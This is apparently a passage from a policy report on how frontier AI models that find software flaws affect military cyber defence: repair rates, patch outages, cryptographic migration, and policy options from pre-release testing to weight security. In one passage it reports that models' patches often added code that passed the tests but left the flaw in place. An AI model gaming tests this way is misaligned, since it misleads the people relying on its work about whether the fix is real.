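If adversaries will have a comparable model within months, restricting access helps only if defenders fix flaws in the meantime. In 2026 some large software companies quickly fixed flaws in their own code, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software fell behind. Armed forces depend on software from both groups, and on specialised software that few outsiders see.

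### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Project Glasswing's first partners had found at least 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, about six weeks after the project began. Anthropic gave few details, because describing a flaw before users have the patch helps attackers. Mozilla had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

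There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. Outsiders can track fixes only in the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself, where progress looks much worse. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 26,153 findings by early September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic had entered about 10 per cent of them in its public record and marked 0.8 per cent as fixed.

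Those percentages don't cover the partners' 10,000 flaws, and most of the 26,153 findings were unchecked candidates. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 patched flaws at the time, about twice Garrity's figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, says a similar gap arose in November because Anthropic's higher figure included every fix a maintainer had released, while VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in the public record.

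A fairer test is how many of the flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers now have a patch. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and the dashboard as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
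|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Twelve per cent is much better than 0.8 per cent, but still low. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the reports from May had passed that limit. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61 per cent of those flaws would still have been open in November. The true share still open may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of its reports were wrong.

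### Where repairs stall

Before defenders repair a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step". Maintainers had received only 1,862 human-reviewed reports.

Maintainers received another 3,225 reports without any outside check, some at their own request. Skipping that check gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to do it. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has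 required reports of low or medium severity to be made in public, where attackers can also read them, because of the number arriving from all sources.

Maintainers with little time also need to know which flaws to fix first, and Claude's severity ratings are little help because they mark most flaws as urgent. Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

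By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the project is failing. If other researchers independently found many of the same flaws while the reports were pending, a foreign intelligence service could also have found them.

Maintainers take an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw after accepting a report of it, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of fixes later prove incomplete or can be bypassed. Even a good patch shows attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits demonstrated. Anthropic's count of 629 includes released patches that many users may not have installed.

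### Why armed forces take longer

The Pentagon struggled with the Ivanti flaws of 2024 even though they affected ordinary remote-login devices and the manufacturer was writing the patches. Repairs to weapons and classified systems face further delays.

Most Pentagon systems need a formal authorisation to operate, in which a senior official accepts the remaining risk. A large software change can reopen that decision. Software that helps fly an aircraft or fire a weapon also needs safety testing, because a faulty patch could kill the crew. Few people would want the services to skip these checks, but a process designed for two updates a year would be hard to run twice a week.

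Older systems are harder to repair. The company that wrote the software for a decades-old weapon may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business, in which case nobody will write a patch unless the military pays for one. An engineer who does write one may have no spare machine to test it on.

Equipment in the field can't always be patched as soon as a patch is ready. A ship's crew can't readily switch off its combat system while on patrol, so the update may have to wait months for the next scheduled maintenance period.

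The armed forces often buy equipment without getting its source code or the right to change it. Only the contractor can then fix a flaw, and it may want a contract amendment first. Lacking the code also makes flaws harder to find, because a military team with Mythos would have to study the finished program, much as a foreign spy would.

These delays matter most for equipment that is slow to patch and connected to other systems, such as the industrial controls that run a base's power or the maintenance systems that exchange data with a contractor. Public figures on how long it takes to patch military equipment are scarce, so the size of the extra delay is uncertain.

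### Repairs that cause outages

On 17 November 2026, NSANet, the internal network NSA staff use for classified information, went offline. The NSA blamed "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities were still fully operational (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

The outage came at the end of a week in which several American computer systems had failed. An overloaded system had stopped air traffic the previous Friday, and JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple had also had failures. Nobody had attributed any of the outages to an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that they were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated effort by a state. He blamed hurried upgrades, saying that many organisations were patching old systems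 at the same time and "taking them down and bringing them back up".

Senator Warner, from the opposing party, largely agreed. He said AI had created pressure to patch large numbers of flaws at once, on systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change". He added that investigators still needed to find out what caused the incidents. Clayton's explanation was general, and the NSA described its own maintenance as routine, so it is not certain that flaws found by AI had anything to do with NSANet.

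Still, the outage shows that maintenance alone can take down a classified network, even at an agency with some of the best engineers in government. The risk grows with the number of changes. Suppose each update has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. A headquarters that installs 20 updates a month has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage that month, and one that installs 100 has about a 39 per cent chance. A fivefold increase in updates is plausible, since one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks this spring contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

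A commander therefore has reason to delay patches during an operation. An enemy would know this and could time its attack for a week when the defenders least wanted to change their systems. Outages caused by repairs also give an attacker some cover, because technicians who have seen three bad updates in a month may blame the next failure on another update.

### Encryption that nobody can simply patch

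On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that an order or a software update really comes from its stated sender. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there, and correcting a programmer's mistake won't remove them. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before the announcement and withheld their methods.

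Three days earlier the NSA had urged everyone who owns, runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the term as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone built one powerful enough. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

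A June order had already told agencies to move their most valuable systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the previous federal deadline was 2035, and that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

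Replacing encryption takes years, partly because so many systems use it. An organisation has to find every place it uses the old algorithms, including in programs it bought long ago, and then change both ends of each connection, since two radios that encrypt differently can't communicate. Computers prove their identity with digital documents called certificates. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the head of the security company Artemis says that 95 per cent of the certificates it sees at its customers still use RSA-2048, an older standard, and that none are post-quantum.

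Hardware is harder to repair. Many devices check their basic software with an algorithm set at the factory, and the NSA warns that owners may be unable to change it during the device's life. Newer algorithms can also need more memory and processing power than an old device has. A military would then have to replace the equipment, and it might have thousands of such devices across ships, vehicles and remote bases.

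A patch protects a machine from the day someone installs it, but new encryption can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A deployment plan from this year may be worthless by 2030, but an informant's name or a submarine's design could still be valuable.

Some security specialists thought the reaction was excessive. Keenan Skelly, who runs Divergent Labs, pointed out that nobody had broken RSA and that the NSA was recommending the same algorithms as before, which she called the "same destination, faster pace". Her description fairly reflected the NSA's advice on 2 December, and the later announcement did not name the affected algorithms. But the new standards may not last either. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published separate research on the two main ones. The company found no practical way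 to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The safest equipment to buy therefore lets its owner change the algorithms again.

Restricting access gives defenders far too little time to repair their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI are rich software companies that know exactly what the weaknesses are, and they still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems. An army with radios from the 1990s will need much longer. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, so another country could find the same weaknesses before the army has finished.

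### How much a few months of repair achieves

A simple calculation shows how much repair speed matters. Suppose defenders know about a fixed set of flaws and fix a constant percentage of those remaining each month. The share still unfixed after *t* months is (1 − *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the monthly repair rate. At 10 per cent a month, 73 per cent of the flaws remain after three months and 53 per cent after six. At 30 per cent a month, 34 per cent remain after three months and 12 per cent after six.

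These two rates are invented, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched another 532 of the open-source flaws it had reported, or about 100 a month, while the number of unpatched reports rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. They were therefore fixing around 3 per cent of the open reports each month. Even if all 532 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, the rate for those older flaws was about 8 per cent a month, still below the slower of the invented rates.

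The formula counts a flaw as closed when somebody writes the patch. The last two columns of the table assume that a military unit installs each patch two months after its release.

| Fixed each month | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | After 3 months, with the delay | After 6 months, with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 90% | 66% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 70% | 24% |

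When repair is fast, the two-month delay doubles the share of flaws still open after six months. Even at the fastest repair rate, a unit with the delay has closed fewer than a third of the flaws after three months. A short restriction on model access therefore does little for a military that installs patches slowly, even if others write the patches quickly.

The calculation leaves out several factors, most of which make the outlook for defenders worse. Programmers keep introducing new flaws, and if these equal 5 per cent of the original number each month, the 10 per cent monthly repair rate leaves 77 per cent of the original number after six months, instead of 53 per cent. Attackers may also find flaws that defenders don't know about, and fixing the known ones would not stop them from using these.

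An attacker who has found several flaws needs only one to work. If defenders fix 30 per cent of the remaining known flaws each month, they will have closed nearly nine in ten after six months. But if an attacker has independently found ten of the original flaws, the chance that at least one is still open is about 71 per cent. Repair helps much more against an attacker who has found only one or two.

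If defenders fix the most exposed and damaging flaws first, the remaining 53 per cent may account for much less than 53 per cent of the danger. But defenders need accurate severity ratings to do this, and Claude's ratings of open-source flaws were often too high.

### Whether AI can speed up repair

The best evidence that AI can help comes from organisations that fix their own code. This spring, Anthropic began selling Claude Security, a tool that searches a customer's software for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Within three weeks, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code immediately, while an open-source fix usually has to wait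 for volunteers. Oracle was also finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The 2,100 patches show how quickly flaws can be patched, but not how many of the patches fully worked. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. It counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some ways of exploiting a flaw, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

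The results are a good reason for armed forces to keep an engineer involved in patching, even though the six flaws were unusually difficult and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. A patch that changes how a program behaves without anyone noticing may be tolerable on a shopping website, but in a fuel-planning system it could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

Better checking may help as much as better patches. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for open-source flaws. It confirms each flaw before contacting the maintainer and includes a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The sample is tiny and KIberblick has an interest in praising its own method, but the result suggests that many maintainers will act on a report when they don't have to spend hours verifying it. Models could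 do more of that checking.

AI models would speed up repairs to military systems, though less than repairs to commercial ones. A model can write a patch overnight and test it on a simulated copy of the system, but installation may still have to wait for a ship to reach port or for an official to authorise the change.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries have warned that defenders have months to prepare. That is enough time for a company like Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws in its own product. An armed force that needs two months to install a patch will use much of that time before its first repairs take effect.

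## Policy options and what each would reduce

To damage a defence network with the help of a frontier model, an adversary has to get access to the model, find a usable flaw, reach the network, impair an important function and stay ahead of the defenders' repairs. The policies debated most in Washington in 2026 target the first step. Armed forces and their suppliers have more control over the other four.

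Restrictions on models also lose their effect over time, while many repairs last. In the earlier invented example of fifty targets, the adversary has an even chance of having a capable model and, if it has one, a one in sixteen chance of damaging each target. If those figures cover a year, an average of about 1.6 targets are damaged. A policy that halves the adversary's chance of having the model for only five months lowers that average by 21 per cent. Even a perfect restriction would lower it by only 42 per cent if it lasted five months. Repairs that halved the chance of reaching each target for the whole year would lower it by 50 per cent. Restrictions work better against the newest abilities, because a developer can restrict each new model in turn.

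### Testing before release

The White House's main policy is voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can choose to give it to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

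Testing restricts access to a model only if a bad result persuades the developer to delay its release or improve its safeguards. The 30-day window may help more with finding flaws, because agencies could use the model on their own systems before anyone else outside the company has it. The draft order from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An organisation that fixes 10 per cent of its remaining flaws each month would fix about 27 per cent in 90 days, but only 10 per cent in 30 days and 5 per cent in 14.

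OpenAI and two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, support the order, according to DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*. They like that it is voluntary. The order can delay a developer by up to a month, which is substantial if, as Anthropic's chief executive says, the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

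Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, thinks the scheme is only half voluntary. A company can decline to hand over its model, but the NSA will still classify it using a secret benchmark that the company can't contest. "You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The order attaches no duties to the label, which partly addresses his complaint. But the Commerce Department could cite a secret score in another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, so a company has good reason to want to see how officials reached the score.

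Choosing the NSA raises a different problem, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep secret some of the flaws it finds while testing a model, and those flaws may also exist in software that American forces use. Few organisations are better qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous. The agency has reportedly been using Mythos both to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but that process would need to work much faster if models found thousands of flaws.

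Outsiders can't tell how many companies are taking part. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models before release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for White House review, and officials were pressing Meta to do the same. But Kosiba named no participating company in August, and his remarks did not establish that the new programme was fully running.

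The tests are also secret. The White House finalised them on 3 August without immediately explaining what they would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A senator asked about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). CAISI did publish results for a Chinese model, Kimi K3, the following month.

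Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. The government could still publish which models it tested, how they compared and whether it asked for changes. Members of Congress asked whether other public models could do the same things as Fable 5, and nobody can answer that without that information.

The largest gap is that the programme excludes open-weight models, as the White House told developers on 4 August. That day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted American open models to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He also argued that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Open models have benefits, such as letting an agency use AI without sending its data to a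 company. However, testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model after a bad test but can't recall published weights.

In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for controls on dangerous abilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

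### A legal power to block a model

A voluntary system depends on companies agreeing to wait. Anthropic instead proposes a law that would let the government make them wait, and its proposal has changed over the year.

Its June framework would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay those that pose catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations if their developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of all frontier AI development. The last would let the government stop risky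 training as well as release, which matters for security because a thief can steal a model before its developer releases it.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was much milder than the company's public position. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also objected that it would override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

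The court requirement is easier to defend than its critics acknowledge, because a judge would ask for evidence. In June, a private letter that included none led to the shutdown of two models worldwide. But "imminent" is a poor test for cyber risk, because an intelligence service that finds a flaw may wait years to use it. The government could therefore have strong evidence that a model was dangerous without being able to show that an attack was coming soon. Letting the government order a short pause immediately, with court review within days, would address both concerns.

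Legislators have been drafting competing bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for months and published it as a discussion draft. Trahan said Mythos's cyber abilities had helped persuade her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill in September. Semafor reported that Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", so a bill that followed his description might not cover cyberattacks. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which improves the chances of a law passing, but the White House could still be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

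OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require evaluations but would not let a bad result block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint's main requirements, including the evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This problem is at least as serious for a law that can block releases, because a company could lose months of revenue over a disputed test. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can run demanding cyber tests, so the main thing missing is agreement on which result should stop a release.

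A blocking power would reduce only the adversary's access to a model, and it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu. Opponents can fairly say that it would hold back American developers while Chinese ones publish their weights. Supporters can reply that only American models have solved AISI's hardest simulated network, so a law that binds American companies covers the most dangerous models for some months at a time. This reply gets weaker as Chinese developers close the gap. A threshold based on computing power is also a crude way to choose which models to cover, since good software can make a smaller model much better at finding flaws.

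### Narrower licences and identity checks

The June directive treated every foreigner as a risk. A narrower licence would let the developer serve approved organisations anywhere and require special permission only for countries or users the government had reason to fear. Lutnick's letter of 26 June was an improvised version of this, restoring access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign staff. Under a permanent scheme, the government would publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and let them appeal. The validated end-user programme in export control law already does something similar for goods, letting approved foreign buyers receive certain items without a licence for each shipment.

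The companies broadly support this approach because their own vetted programmes work the same way. Ondrejka wants it for people who defend American networks. The 2 June order takes a similar approach by having officials help select trusted partners. It also directs CISA to make frontier models easier to access for some of the defenders who have had the least access, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

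Vetting applicants for such a scheme costs money and takes time. A port authority that waits three months for approval loses most of the benefit of early access. Small organisations would probably wait longest, since they have no lawyers to fill in the forms.

Checking customers' identities could reduce adversaries' access to frontier models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, and Anthropic already asks some users for a photo ID. On their own, however, such checks could miss some adversaries while rejecting many honest customers. Suppose a million people apply for accounts, a hundred of them work for hostile intelligence services, and a check catches 90 per cent of the hostile applicants while wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of the honest ones. The check would stop 90 hostile applicants and admit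 the other ten, and it would also reject about 10,000 honest customers.

The same check works better when there are few applicants. With 5,000 applicants, five of them hostile, it would reject about 50 honest ones and have a 59 per cent chance of catching all five hostile ones. Careful vetting is therefore best saved for the versions with fewer safeguards. For ordinary accounts, a developer can learn more from how a customer uses the model than from a passport. Anthropic caught the 2025 espionage campaign from how the accounts were being used. Identity checks on ordinary accounts mainly make it harder for someone to return after the developer closes their account.

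### Guarding the weights and the answers

Licences and checks achieve little if an adversary can steal the model or train a copy on its answers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a conference in June that AI companies "have a responsibility" to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). It is fair to expect the companies to pay for most of the protection, because they chose to build the models, profit from them and control the computers that hold the weights.

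But no company can match a foreign intelligence service on its own. For example, it doesn't know which of its employees a foreign service has approached, while the FBI might. Trump accepted this in his June memorandum, which directs officials including Hegseth and the NSA's director to work with companies on protocols against theft and copying, and with industry on securing data centres (Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026)).

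Better protection of model weights slows a developer down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Limiting who can access the weights also makes research less convenient. These drawbacks are worth accepting even if restricting sales turns out to be a mistake, because nobody can supervise a stolen copy.

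Distillation is harder to prevent because a laboratory copying a model can look much like a large customer. Developers can limit each customer's queries, look for patterns across accounts and warn each other about suspicious ones. A determined laboratory can spread its queries over many accounts, and Chinese laboratories would keep improving their models without answers from American ones. Even so, making each new Chinese model lag a few more weeks behind American ones may be quite valuable if the measures mainly inconvenience heavy users.

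### Keeping the armed forces supplied

The next options protect the military's own use of AI. They limit how much work stops if a supplier, data centre or connection fails, but most do nothing to prevent an adversary from getting a model.

The Pentagon has already signed up several suppliers. To make them interchangeable, it has to connect its software to every model in the same way, test each model on the same tasks, and have units practise switching. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in a given month, and there is a further 1 per cent chance that something stops them all, such as a shortage of computing power. The chance of having no model is then about 6 per cent with one supplier, 1.2 per cent with two, and 1.0 per cent with three. A second supplier therefore greatly reduces the risk of losing access, but a third hardly reduces it further,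 because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared failure.

Running a copy of a model in a military data centre would address that shared failure, because the copy would keep working through a cut cable or a dispute with the developer. If Mythos has the reported 8 trillion parameters at one byte each, loading it would take about 42 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and answering users' questions would take more memory. At an assumed $50,000 each, the 42 processors would cost about $2 million, a small sum for the Pentagon. Serving a million people at once would take many such sets, so it makes sense to reserve local copies for work that can't wait, such as defending networks and moving supplies.

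Developers have reason to dislike giving the Pentagon their weights, because each additional copy could be stolen. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year, ten sites would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one theft. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping copies at only two or three well-guarded sites and accepting a slightly older model. A six-month-old version would handle most of the same tasks, and an adversary would gain less by stealing it.

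A cheaper option is for the Pentagon to write protections into its contracts. It could require six months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model, help moving to another, and a frozen version that keeps running during any dispute. The June memorandum already bars suppliers from cutting off a system without approval. It also lets the government end suppliers' contracts, a power that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) connects to the dispute with Anthropic. That power is a poor remedy for dependence, because ending the contract also ends the supply. A contract with a supplier also cannot bind the Commerce Department, whose letter cut off parts of the NSA in June. The government could fix that by exempting its own forces from any future order.

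Some suppliers will also refuse terms that let the military use a model in ways they object to. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, as it has done before, but each refusal leaves it with fewer suppliers. Terms about notice and handover would be much easier to agree on than terms about permitted uses, and would give the military most of the protection it needs.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the Pentagon more information about the companies it depends on. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights, what attacks they have suffered and how their models have misbehaved, and confirm this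 information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and flaws in a model within seven days of learning that they are serious.

The bill would help the Pentagon respond to a compromised model, and it might lead companies to improve their security to avoid having to report failures. It would add paperwork, though little for companies of that size. A more serious objection is that the Pentagon would hold a detailed account of every major developer's defences, which foreign intelligence services would try to obtain. The department could reduce that risk by asking for less detail and inspecting the rest at the companies' offices. The 72-hour period also starts only when the company discovers the incident, and a skilled thief may go unnoticed for months.

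Even with all of these measures, forces need a way to work without AI. Each headquarters would choose the few tasks that can't stop, keep written procedures and current data for them, and practise them regularly with the models switched off. In 2015, the US Naval Academy similarly brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because satellite navigation might fail. Practice reduces the damage from any attack on the military's models, including one that only makes people distrust them.

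Such drills are useful even if, as commanders may object, staff working by hand could never match the pace of a campaign like the one against Iran. The fallback only has to keep essential work going until the model is available again. Being able to plan 100 strikes a day by hand is much better than being unable to plan any.

### Isolating and repairing networks

Isolation is the option that most directly limits an attacker's access to a system. The most sensitive military networks are already isolated. The best remaining candidates are systems connected out of habit or convenience, such as a base's power controls or a maintenance computer that a supplier services remotely. Britain's cyber security agency has recommended this to organisations generally. Disconnecting a machine costs little at first, but technicians then have to travel to it, and staff have to carry in data and patches by hand.

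The main argument against isolating a system is that isolated systems are patched slowly, so an intruder who gets in finds older flaws. Isolation is usually still worthwhile for a system that few people need to reach. In the earlier comparison of a remote-login server with an isolated weapons computer, the isolated machine's lower chance of being reached protected it far more than patching could have. Isolating a logistics system that exchanges data with hundreds of companies all day would cause much of the disruption that an enemy wanted.

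Those systems depend on repair, so the engineers who maintain military software need early access to the best models, including engineers at small contractors whose products no company in Glasswing would think to check. The 2 June order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators are to scan for flaws together, confirm them and decide which to patch first. This could spare maintainers the duplicate and mistaken reports that have taken up much of their time. Anthropic (2026) also wants public investment in making cyberattacks harder to carry out, as the second half of its June framework.

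A shared list of unpatched flaws would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The clearinghouse can lower that risk by deleting each report once it reaches the people who can fix the flaw, and by storing each product's list separately. Without coordination, the same reports would still exist, but in dozens of places with uneven security.

The order's weakest part is funding. It told budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for finding vulnerabilities with AI, and it made all its measures subject to available appropriations. Fixing flaws, rather than finding them, is now the bottleneck. In early November, about 4,500 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. If each took an engineer a week to fix, at an assumed $250,000 a year, fixing all of them would cost about $22 million. The main difficulty is that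 few people know each program well enough to change it safely. Money can't immediately increase their number, but it can pay volunteers who already know the code to work on it full time.

Repairing military equipment would cost far more than restricting access to AI models, because the services would have to buy spare machines for testing, pay contractors to change old software and replace some hardware entirely. But repairs also protect against criminals, flaws found without AI and unannounced models, and no restriction on access does all of that.

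### Guarantees for allies

Under an allied guarantee of the kind Woodward and Rogoyski propose, the United States would promise that future restrictions won't cut off agreed users in allied countries without notice. The simplest version is an exception written into the export rules in advance, with a list of countries and a minimum notice period. The Commerce Department set a precedent in April 2024, when it removed many of its licence requirements for exports to Australia and Britain to support the three countries' defence partnership.

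Guaranteeing allies access to American frontier models helps their defenders find flaws and recover from attacks, and it indirectly protects American troops who use allied ports and power grids. The United States would lose some leverage, which Washington may not want to give up, because allies would have less reason to fear losing access in a dispute. But without a guarantee, allies who fear a cut-off will spend money on substitutes, and some will use Chinese open-weight models in the meantime.

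Giving allies access would increase the risk of leaks, because each allied user is another organisation for an adversary to target. But an allied cyber agency is probably a harder target than many of the 200 companies that already had access by June. A more serious problem is that a president could withdraw the guarantee as quickly as the Commerce Department sent its letter. Congress could make it harder to withdraw by putting it into law. An ally could also ask to run a copy of a model in its own data centres, which would protect its access even if a president ignored the guarantee, but developers would accept that only for a few governments.

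### Agreements with adversaries

States could also agree not to attack certain targets, most obviously nuclear command. This would make both sides safer, because a country that found an intruder in its warning systems might think a first strike was coming. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover attacks on the networks that carry those decisions.

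A mutual promise to stay out of certain networks would work by making an attacker less willing to impair a function, even if it has the means. The United States would lose some intelligence, since its own agencies would have to stay out of the same networks. Compliance would also be nearly impossible to verify, because spying and preparing an attack look alike, and a defender who finds no intruder can't be sure there isn't one. In 2015 Xi Jinping and President Obama agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

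Nuclear command poses a further difficulty because some of the satellites and radio links that carry nuclear orders also serve ordinary forces, and China would want to disrupt those in a war over Taiwan. A promise covering only nuclear command systems with no other military use would be easier to keep. Even if neither side fully trusted the promise, it would give a government a reason to call before retaliating. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which either government could use for such a call. Amodei welcomed those steps and wants wider cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping export controls.

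None of this would restrain criminals, and Russia, Iran and North Korea would need separate agreements. Ports, pipelines and contractors would also be hard to protect by treaty, because they are the targets an attacker would most want in a war.

### The options against the five steps

In the table, "main" marks the step on which an option mostly acts and "some" marks a smaller or less certain effect.

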